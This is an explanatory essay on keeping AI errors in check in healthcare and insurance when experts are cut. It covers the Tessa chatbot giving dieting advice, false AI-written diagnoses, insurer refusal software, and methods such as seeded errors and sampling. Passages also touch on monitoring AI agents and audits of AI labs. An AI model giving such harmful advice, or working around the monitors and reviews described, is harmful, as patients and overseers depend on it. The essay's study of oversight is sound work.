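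The dieting advice was a different kind of failure, because no eating disorders specialist had written it. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, had added an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI, which composes new text instead of choosing from a script. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity and that it would have refused. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it also contained a proprietary AI algorithm.

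NEDA had received warnings. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, sent it screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws said those lines were part of the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written them. Both could be right if someone else added the lines. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the new generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen the feature give an unsuitable answer, yet the charity's leaders did not learn that the feature existed.

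Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who had struggled for years with an eating disorder, tried the chatbot Tessa in late May. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. It also suggested she buy skin calipers to measure her body fat, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*.

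When Maxwell described this publicly, NEDA's vice president of communications, Sarah Chase, accused her of promoting "a flat out lie". Chase had earlier assured reporters that Tessa "can't go off script". Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reports that after Maxwell shared screenshots, Chase briefly apologised and then deleted the comments. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that the psychologist Alexis Conason reproduced the problem. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than 24 hours after it received the screenshots.

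Maxwell acknowledged that the advice might sound harmless to most people, so an ordinary quality check could well have passed it. The helpline's staff included people who had recovered from an eating disorder, and they would probably have seen the danger at once. But no report shows that they ever reviewed Tessa's answers, and Cass installed the new feature while NEDA still employed them. The dismissals therefore didn't cause this error to be missed, although they would have left NEDA with fewer people able to recognise the next one. More than 2,500 people had used Tessa, and outsiders can't tell how many received similar advice.

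On 7 June Thompson said that NEDA had made separate decisions about the helpline and Tessa, and that people might have conflated them. She said NEDA had not meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection. Social Care Today (2023) reports that Fitzsimmons-Craft told the BBC that Tessa was "never intended to be a replacement for the helpline". That claim is hard to reconcile with Thompson's email to volunteers in March, which described "changes from the Helpline to Tessa". But it is true of the software, because even a faultless Tessa could only have taught its course. NEDA therefore could not have judged from good course results whether it could do without the helpline.

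### A false diagnosis in a patient's notes

In 2025 a man in London who did not have diabetes received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. Fortune (2025) traced the invitation to a summary in his medical record by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. The summary listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, and included a made-up hospital address. It had appeared around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis.

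The patient assumed that the letter was a clerical mistake. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them looked through his notes together, according to an account republished by Patient Safety Learning. Nobody had asked the nurse to check the AI's work, and the nurse caught the error while doing another job. A manager deciding how many nurses the practice needs for blood tests would be unlikely to count this kind of check.

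Once a false diagnosis is in the record, anyone who uses the record later may treat it as fact. That is why the screening service sent its letter, and a doctor might have changed a prescription for the same reason. The best time to catch such an error is before anyone saves the summary, by comparing it with the hospital's letter. NHS officials called the incident a one-off human error. That may fairly describe the checking, but it doesn't explain why the software produced the diagnosis. There is no sign that staff cuts played a part.

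AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note, can make similar mistakes. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 of them are in use. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found drug use falsely attributed to her in a medical letter. *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026) covers a test of three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and the scribe recorded that the clinician had applied the splint.

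A clinician who reads that note a few minutes later will probably remember the brace, but a far more experienced colleague who reads it next month has nothing to compare it with, and the sentence is clear and medically sensible. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) also describes such mistakes as hard to detect. Catching errors in notes therefore depends more on having been in the room than on general expertise, so a hospital that gives its doctors no time to read their own notes can't make up for it by hiring an expert to review them later.

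Discharge letters sent from a hospital to a family doctor carry the same risk. Chelsea and Westminster, an NHS trust in London, has used AI to help write them since August 2025, and the NHS plans to extend the tool nationally. Doctors' organisations want more evidence that the tool is safe before that happens, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*. The family doctor was not at the hospital, so the hospital doctor who approves the letter may be the last person able to notice an omission.

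### Refusals that nobody appeals

A health insurer's mistake can harm a patient even if every medical record is correct. Suppose a surgeon asks the insurer to approve an urgent back operation, and the insurer's software recommends refusal because it misses a sentence saying that the patient is losing feeling in one leg. A reviewer at the insurer can catch the error by reading the request. If no reviewer does, only the surgeon or the patient can challenge the refusal, and the patient may get worse while waiting for an answer.

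A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, concerns this kind of review. The plaintiffs allege that the company stopped paying for care that patients' doctors considered necessary, and that it did so using nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed some of the claims but let others proceed, including a claim that the company broke its promise to have clinical staff and physicians make the decisions.

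The plaintiffs allege that the company disciplined employees who departed from the tool's estimates, not that it cut staff. If the allegation is true, employing more experts would have made little difference, because reviewers who can't safely disagree with the software won't correct its errors.

An insurer cannot work out from appeals how often it is wrong. Suppose it refuses 1,000 requests, ten patients appeal and nine of them win. At least nine refusals were wrong, but the number could be as high as 999, because nobody has rechecked the other 990. People who are very ill, or who assume that the insurer must be right, may be the least likely to appeal.

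### Missing information in triage

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and who should provide it. NHS England plans to offer an AI triage tool to everyone who uses its app by April 2028, after a trial it calls successful. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers and directs the patient to a family doctor, a pharmacy, an emergency department or another service. It may well be more consistent than a receptionist who is in a hurry.

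Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) includes a complaint about a different system, also called Anima. The patient wrote that several times the doctor had not seen information the patient had entered, "which led to things being missed", and blamed AI summaries for making the system dangerous. This single account doesn't establish whether the AI left the information out or the doctor overlooked it, and it doesn't mention staffing.

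If a summary does leave something out, the error can be harder to stop than the false diabetes diagnosis. A patient might report a cough and, further down the form, chest pain when climbing stairs. If the summary mentions only the cough, the doctor sees an ordinary request and offers an appointment next week. Nothing in the summary gives the doctor a reason to question it, whereas the nurse in London had a strange diagnosis to ask about. The patient could mention the pain again but may assume that the doctor already knows. Someone without much medical training could catch the omission by reading the original form, but the summary is meant to save staff from reading it.

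### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that a health service can safely give some of its experts' work to AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial in which AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

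*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers that screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers. These are cancers that a screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening was due.

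| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the 2025 analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also presents its interval cancer result as fewer missed cancers, but the difference between 82 with AI and 93 without could easily be chance. The true rate with AI could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. The researchers had set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by 20% or more, and they succeeded.

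Screening also found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still have helped those women, but some of the tumours may have been harmless. The trial covered only one round of screening, so it can't show how many were harmless.

MASAI supports reducing one kind of double-checking, but not dispensing with experts. The standard group had about 2.07 readings per woman and the AI-supported group about 1.15. Nearly all the reduction came from omitting the second reader when the software rated the risk as low, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Gommers said that the study "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI", according to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During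 Screening* (2026).

The order of events also matters, because the researchers tested the system while half of the women still had standard screening, and they checked the results for the first 80,033 before the trial was complete. At that point, Sánchez reports, detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, enough to show that it had not fallen. If the software had performed badly, the radiologists would still have been available to return to reading every mammogram twice. Many Swedish regions are now adopting the method, partly because breast radiologists are scarce.

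MASAI did not test the software without the trial's staffing, so a clinic that copied only the software could not rely on its results. Fourteen of the trial's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and less experienced readers are more easily misled by wrong suggestions. One round also cannot show whether skills fade over time, a concern that the Polish colonoscopy study raised. The 44% reduction applies only to readings, and radiologists have other work, so it does not mean that a clinic needs 44% fewer of them.

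AuntMinnie's opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* argues that removing radiologists would save little, since their pay is less than 1% of hospital operating costs. That can still be a lot of money. The piece's stronger objection is that AI suppliers disclaim responsibility for diagnoses, so without a radiologist it may be unclear who is responsible for a missed cancer.

### An AI aid in the consulting room

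Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested AI in a much more open-ended job than the narrow, repetitive one it partly took over in mammography. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by AI. The researchers chose difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, selected at random, the doctor could see an AI aid that listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. At the end of each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

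After statistical adjustment, the list included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the aid and 62.3% without it. The true gain could plausibly be between 3 and 23 percentage points. The doctors' first choice was also right more often with the aid, but that difference could be due to chance.

To look for overreliance, the researchers examined the consultations in which the aid's leading suggestion was wrong. Doctors who could see the suggestion gave a matching first diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%). The aid also ran in the background of consultations where doctors couldn't see its suggestions, and those doctors made the same mistake in 19 of 47 cases (40%). Overreliance therefore doesn't explain all the matches in the first group, since some symptoms point towards the wrong illness.

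After adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion was associated with 17 more matching errors per 100 cases. The effect may be real, but the data are also consistent with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of 37 per 100 cases. The experiments with planted errors make overreliance more plausible than this trial alone does.

The trial is weak evidence for employing less capable doctors and relying on the aid. Those who did worst without the aid gained about 35 points from it, while the best gained nothing measurable, but the researchers judged ability by the same unaided consultations that they then compared with the aided ones. A good doctor who had an unlucky run would count as weak, and would probably have done better in the other consultations even without the aid. The same problem affects the finding that the aid helped greatly in the hardest cases and slightly reduced accuracy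 in the easiest. If that pattern is real, the average benefit could be much smaller in an ordinary clinic, where most cases are easier, than in the trial.

The doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague, which probably made the aid seem more useful than it would be in practice. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the aid. However, the trial took place in spring 2025 with GPT-4o, and current models are much better. Consultations took about 11% longer with the aid, so it did not free any of the doctors' time. The trial is therefore evidence for giving doctors better tools, but it provides very little evidence about whether a clinic could manage with fewer doctors.

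### How to tell whether staff cuts harm patients

ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026). Incident reports can reveal kinds of error that nobody had thought of. But, like a firm's own error log, they leave out errors that nobody notices, so they can't show whether errors have become more common after a staff cut.

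A hospital therefore needs to count harm that comes to light whether or not its own staff notice the mistake. Interval cancers are a good example, because a tumour that the radiologists missed eventually causes symptoms. For triage, a hospital could count the patients who needed emergency admission within a week of the system sending them home or to a pharmacy. An insurer could ask independent doctors to reassess a random sample of its refusals, including those nobody appealed. Errors in notes may never cause a recognisable event, so a hospital would have to compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the consultations, if patients had agreed to be recorded.

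The hospital would also have to separate the effect of the staff cut from the effect of the software. If it introduces AI and dismisses a third of its triage nurses in the same month, either change could have caused a later rise in emergency admissions. The most useful comparison is between departments that use the same AI but differ in whether they have cut staff. The hospital would need to record how many people were on duty in each department, how experienced they were and how long they had to review each case. It would also have to allow for how ill the patients were, since managers may cut staff first where the work is easiest.

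Serious harm is rare, so studies need many patients to detect a change in its rate. Suppose 1% of the patients whom a triage system sends home need emergency admission within a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%, researchers would need about 7,700 patients sent home by departments that had cut staff and the same number from departments that had not. They would need more if the departments also differed for reasons other than the cuts, as they usually do. Few hospitals could supply enough patients alone, so several would have to agree on the same definitions and pool their records.

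## How to design checks when few experts remain

A firm about to cut staff cannot wait for studies of that size and has to design its checks using what it knows now. It has to do much of this work before anyone leaves, because the people it plans to dismiss may be the only ones who know which mistakes to look for.

### Listing the critical tasks

The firm can begin by listing its critical tasks. For each one, it writes down what a wrong result would look like, who would recognise it, and how the firm would find out if nobody did. For an insurer that sells home and health cover, part of the list might look like this:

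| Critical task | A wrong result | Who would recognise it | If nobody did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on urgent operations | The software overlooks a symptom and recommends refusal | Two nurses with surgical experience | The patient gets worse |
| Setting access to medical reports | Staff who settle burst-pipe claims can open them | One systems administrator | The insurer might never find out |
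| Restarting benefit payments after a breakdown | The system skips some patients | One handler, who retires in March | Patients complain within weeks |

Relying on one named person is a weak safeguard, because people fall ill and resign. This insurer needs a second person who can restart the payments before March, and it should not cut the systems team until somebody else can judge who should see medical reports. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) trace many later failures to this stage. They argue that when nobody has settled who is responsible for what, people start monitoring passively and lose track of what the system is doing. Their paper synthesizes other research and doesn't measure how often this happens.

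The insurer also has to test the people it names, since confidence is a poor guide to who catches errors. It can give each of them twenty old files, some with known mistakes. Experienced handlers can collect these files in the month or two before the cut by keeping a copy of every settlement they send back and noting what was wrong with it. The insurer will need the collection again later, and nobody can assemble it once the handlers have gone.

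### Enough reviewers, with the power to stop the system

Suppose the insurer's software drafts 1,000 settlements a week, people review 30% of them, and each review takes 12 minutes. The reviews would take 60 hours a week, which is most of the working time of two reviewers.

AI systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The system that needed less review may have been better at flagging doubtful answers. At the insurer, the difference would be about 19 hours of review a week, roughly half a job, so it makes sense to measure the review load in a trial before deciding how many reviewers to keep.

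An average week is also the wrong basis for staffing. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical incident that produces 5,000 warnings at a company whose staff normally review about 50 a week. Clearing them at that pace would take nearly two years, though people could presumably work faster in an emergency. An insurer can limit this danger by pausing the software whenever files have waited more than two days for review. Managers will notice the resulting delays, whereas they wouldn't notice if too few reviewers rushed and approved files carelessly.

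*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An employer can meet all four more easily than it can make someone an expert. In an insurance office, a reviewer who must ask a manager before stopping a payment lacks causal power, and one who cannot open the surgeon's letter lacks epistemic access. A reviewer ten hours into a shift may lack self-control, and one who earns a bonus for each closed file has the wrong intentions.

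Noticing a problem quickly is of limited use if stopping the system takes much longer. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system raised a warning within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to end the run. An insurer can rehearse the steps from warning to shutdown and time them. Reviewers will hesitate less if they are not penalised for pauses that turn out to be unnecessary.

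Making reviewers correct the errors they find can lead them to miss more. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, those who had to correct the AI errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. It may therefore be better for a reviewer to flag a bad settlement and have a colleague correct it, provided the firm counts that colleague's hours too.

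### Limits on what the AI can do alone

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that neither testing before release nor reviewing finished work can catch all of an agent's errors. Nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and some actions can't be undone by the time anyone reads the result. The firm therefore has to restrict what the agent can do while it is running.

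Restrictions on the software can depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A health insurer might let its software approve an urgent operation but require a clinician to sign every refusal, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money while a wrong refusal can leave the patient disabled. A home insurer's software might pay up to $1,000 on a burst-pipe claim by itself but wait for a person's approval if the customer's bank details have changed in the past month.

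The insurer can easily make many actions reversible. It can hold each payment for 24 hours, archive records instead of deleting them, and save the old version of a file before the AI changes it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, written after Amazon's outages, recommends rollback mechanisms and requiring agents to cite up-to-date sources. The citation requirement would help most against advice drawn from an outdated internal page.

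A payment limit or a 24-hour delay works even when nobody has recognised the error, so these measures are especially useful to a firm with few experts. But the evidence for them comes more from incidents than from trials, and staff who receive too many approval requests would learn to click through them. Better displays may not solve that problem. In three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a record of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display made people faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

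### Changes made by the vendor

An AI system may change after it has passed a firm's tests, as the charity NEDA discovered with its chatbot. The firm's contract can require the vendor to announce any change to the model, its instructions or its information sources, and can allow the firm to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

Retesting need not take much of an expert's time. The insurer can run both versions on 5,000 old claims and ask an expert to settle only those where the answers differ. If the answers differ on 150 claims and each takes half an hour to settle, the expert needs 75 hours. Suppose the new version is right on 110 of them, the old version on 30 and neither on ten. The new version makes 80 fewer errors, but the expert should look closely at the 30 claims that it newly gets wrong. If most of them involve medical bills, the insurer could use the new version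 for house claims and keep the old one for medical claims.

This comparison misses errors that both versions make, so it shows whether the software has got better or worse but not how good it is. The insurer also has to keep the test files from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the product to them. Staff can run the same hundred files every week to catch unannounced changes, but they first need to learn how much variation is normal, because AI systems often give slightly different results from one run to the next.

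### Practice without the AI, and near misses

Gartner advises firms to keep manual checks as a backup and have employees practice core skills through simulations, rotations and shadowing. It offers no evidence on which of these works best.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for practising without AI help. In its mathematical model, an AI handles 80% of cases correctly and people learn from 30 practice cases. If the AI led on all 30, having those people work independently afterwards is worth 0.78 a case on the model's scale, slightly less than the 0.80 from letting the AI lead again. If they practised independently, it is worth 0.85, because they have learned to handle some of the cases the AI gets wrong. Nobody has shown that real employees learn this way, but the model explains why practice with the AI switched on may not be enough.

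A reviewer could settle seven claims a week from the original documents, without seeing the AI's draft until the end. At half an hour each, that would take three and a half hours. Two reviewers would cover about 640 claims in a working year, and comparing their decisions with the AI's drafts would reveal mistakes by the software, mistakes by the reviewers and real differences of opinion. For the same money, the insurer would keep its reviewers in practice and measure how often errors occur.

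A near miss is an error that somebody stops before it does harm. Recording how that person found it shows whether the planned checks work. A planned review that catches a wrong refusal has worked, but if a nurse happens to ask about a strange diagnosis while taking blood, as in London, the planned checks have already failed. A log that doesn't separate planned catches from lucky ones will make a weak system look strong. Staff also won't report errors if managers use the log to judge those who do.

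### How many outputs to check

Suppose 1% of the AI's outputs are wrong. A reviewer who picks outputs at random and recognises every error must check 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If she recognises only half the errors she sees, she must check 598.

The calculation starts with the chance that a single file produces a recognised error, which is the error rate *h* multiplied by the detection rate *d*. The chance of finding nothing in *n* files is (1 − *hd*)ⁿ. The required sample is the smallest *n* that brings this down to 5%:

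n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − hd), rounded up

| AI error rate | Reviewer recognises every error | Half of them | A fifth of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 | 149,786 |

When expertise is lost, reviewers must therefore check more files. A novice who recognises a fifth of errors needs to check almost 1,500 files to match an expert who recognises every error and checks 299.

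Sampling also measures the error rate but catches few of the errors. If 10,000 settlements include 100 wrong ones, a random sample of 299 will contain about three, and the other 97 or so will go out to customers. The sample protects people only if the insurer has decided beforehand what it will do when the sample contains too many errors, such as pausing the software or reviewing every settlement.

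Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when reviewing everything is worthwhile. Under the paper's assumptions, checking pays if the AI's error rate is above this threshold:

minutes to find an error ÷ (minutes lost if it escapes − minutes to fix it now)

If an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to fix and 600 to sort out if it is missed, the threshold error rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. If a missed error does harm equivalent to 1,000 hours of work, the threshold falls to about one error in 12,000 outputs. To show with 95% confidence that its software met that threshold, a firm would need to check about 36,000 outputs without finding an error, so it will have to keep reviewing everything for many critical tasks. The formula assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error, which is optimistic when few experts remain.

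Lijo also shows that an AI reviewer can miss errors when it is told the software is more accurate than it is. The reviewer checked drafts containing nine figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafts' error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may react differently, but a firm has little reason to repeat a vendor's accuracy claims to its reviewers before testing them. In Lijo's model, too much trust also wastes more time than too little. With the values given above, overestimating the software's reliability tenfold can waste 33.5 minutes per task, while underestimating it tenfold wastes seven.

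### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

All these calculations need a detection rate. A firm can estimate one by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs. Programmers in the 1970s did this with bugs, borrowing the idea from a radar system that used it to keep its operators alert.

Suppose the insurer adds 50 wrong settlements to a month's 2,000 drafts. Its reviewers find 30 of them, so their detection rate is about 60%. In the same month they find 12 real errors. If they caught 60% of those too, about 20 were present and eight escaped:

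real errors present ≈ real errors found ÷ detection rate

Fifty seeded errors give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 30 of them, the result is consistent with a true detection rate from about 46% to 72%. Because reviewers also found 12 real errors, that range implies a total of about 17 to 26 real errors, before allowing for chance in the 12.

The method assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot, and this assumption matters more than the number of planted errors. In the EduPanel experiment by Dong and colleagues, reviewers rejected 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest. If the insurer planted only blatant errors and its reviewers caught 55% of them, finding 12 real errors would suggest that about 22 were present. But if the real errors were subtle and reviewers caught only 29% of them, there would be about 41.

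Airports have the same problem. Their X-ray machines project images of guns and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags, and under European rules screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at one airport to rate how realistic 600 of these images looked. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The airport's screeners normally detected 88% of the projected threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught only about 82% of the rest. Screeners judged 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags, so a seeded error in a very simple claim may also be easy to recognise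 as fake.

The insurer's best source of realistic seeds is the real mistakes that its experienced handlers saved before they left. Someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the seeds and withdraw each one before the insurer pays a false claim or sends a patient a false refusal.

Seeded errors can also make reviewers better at finding real ones. People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T, and showed the students where it was, they found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. Earlier researchers had tried making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the screen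 they had not looked at, but neither solved the problem.

The benefit depended on the seeds resembling the real targets. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. An insurer that seeds only duplicate invoices might therefore train its reviewers to find little besides duplicates.

More alert reviewers may also raise more false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people looked for cancerous blood cells and received feedback on practice images. When half of the practice images showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest of their work but wrongly flagged more healthy ones.

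Planting 50 errors raises the share of the insurer's drafts that are wrong from 1% to 3.4%. The 60% detection rate may therefore fall if the insurer stops planting them. Even now, the rate may overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch, because people behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. American regulators nonetheless require airport screeners and clinical laboratories to take such tests during normal work. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' work at the leading AI companies.

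### Comparing the methods of review

The table compares five ways to check 10,000 settlements. It assumes that checking a draft takes 12 minutes, settling a claim from scratch takes 30, and automated tests raise 200 alerts.

| Method | Staff time | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every draft | 2,000 hours | Subtle errors in plausible drafts |
| Random sample of 598 drafts | 120 hours | Nearly everything outside the sample |
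| Independent second reading of 598 claims | 299 hours | Nearly everything outside the sample, and errors that the reader shares with the AI |
| Automated tests on every draft | 40 hours, plus upkeep | Missing information, and anything nobody thought to test |
| Outside auditors, 299 claims from scratch | 150 hours, at higher rates | Whatever the firm doesn't show them or they don't know about it |

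Under full review, a person reads every word but can still miss an error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an American case in which a lawyer's filing cited court decisions that did not exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, and the error was not corrected until the appeal. The paper also cites a finding that 1.47% of AI-written clinical summaries contained invented statements and 3.45% contained omissions. A doctor who reads ten summaries a day might not see an invented statement for a week, but a hospital that produces 10,000 summaries would have nearly 150 that contain one.

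Reviewers do better when the software points them to the evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked debt cases in which the person sued had not responded. With an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages, they were 6% more accurate and took over 25% less time on each requirement. An insurer could have its software show the photograph and policy clause that support each payment.

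An independent second reader who decides before seeing the AI's answer is not influenced by it. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies the same principle to social science by placing human decisions before the results become visible, but it did not observe how people behave when making those decisions. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on having two people search for rare targets as mixed.

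How a firm combines reviewers' opinions can matter as much as how many reviewers it has. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 10% of the cells were cancerous and individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes among seven people missed even more, because a majority vote is right only when most of the voters are. Suppose each of three claims reviewers catches 40% of errors, independently of the others. A majority vote catches 35%, but investigating whenever any reviewer objects catches 78%. If each reviewer also objects to 10% of correct settlements, that rule sends 27% of them for a second look. For urgent operations, that much extra checking would be reasonable.

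It also helps to ask reviewers for the probability of an error instead of a yes or no. In the field experiment, pooled yes-or-no answers from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Pooled probabilities missed about 9% after the researchers corrected for people's tendency to guess too low.

Automated tests can be simple rules, such as a search for invoices that the insurer has already paid, or AI systems that read each draft. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers with little time might therefore be most useful if they check drafts for omissions, using a list of what each draft should contain. Litvak did not count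 false alarms, so combining the AI reviewers may also have produced many of them.

An AI reviewer's average score can hide a specific weakness. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one system caught about half of the errors planted in the numbers, mathematics and general reasoning of astrophysics papers, but only 9% of those planted in citations. Improving an AI's detection of some kinds of error does not help with kinds it cannot detect at all. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in a US food-aid programme. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases met the target in 21 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised this to 27.

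Outside auditors have no stake in the staff cut, but they depend on the firm for access. Pistillo and colleagues point out that, in addition to the redactions, a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway through METR's assessment of Anthropic. An insurer can reduce this problem by writing the auditor's access into the contract before the work begins. Auditors may also lack the departed staff's tacit knowledge. A retired handler who comes back for two days a month would have that knowledge, and could seed the errors without telling the managers which files to watch.

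### The objection that review becomes a formality

A firm could adopt all these measures on paper and still have a tired employee who approves whatever appears on the screen and takes the blame when it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) makes this case against human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other documents Green examined, some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that a person be able to override it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

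Green argues that none of the three kinds of human oversight policy reliably protects anyone. An agency can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone approve each one. People who can override an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases, as when American judges detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release. Policies that call for meaningful human involvement never define it, and the measures they suggest, such as explaining the algorithm's reasoning, can lead people to trust wrong answers more.

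Human oversight can then do harm, in Green's view, by making a bad system look safe and shifting blame to the person with the least power over it. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, but the department's leaders had chosen to use software that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time. An insurer could shift blame in the same way if it kept two of its ten handlers and had each approve 400 settlements a day, which leaves 72 seconds per file. When a wrong payment went out, the insurer could blame the handler who signed it, even though the manager who set the quota had made the error likely.

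In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and that it can create an illusion of control. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, and assigning it to people with the training, time and authority to do it. They also recommend more than one layer of oversight. In an insurance office, for example, a handler might correct a single settlement, an analyst might notice that the software underpays for floors across all claims, and a compliance officer might have the power to make the insurer fix it. They have not tested whether offices that follow this framework let fewer errors through.

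The critique also applies less strongly to tasks where reviewers can check the answer. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that a judge cannot check when deciding, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A claims handler can compare the invoice with the photograph, and the people who reviewed debt cases could read the documents. Reviewers with such evidence have a better chance of catching errors, although the airport and hospital studies show that people still miss things in plain view.

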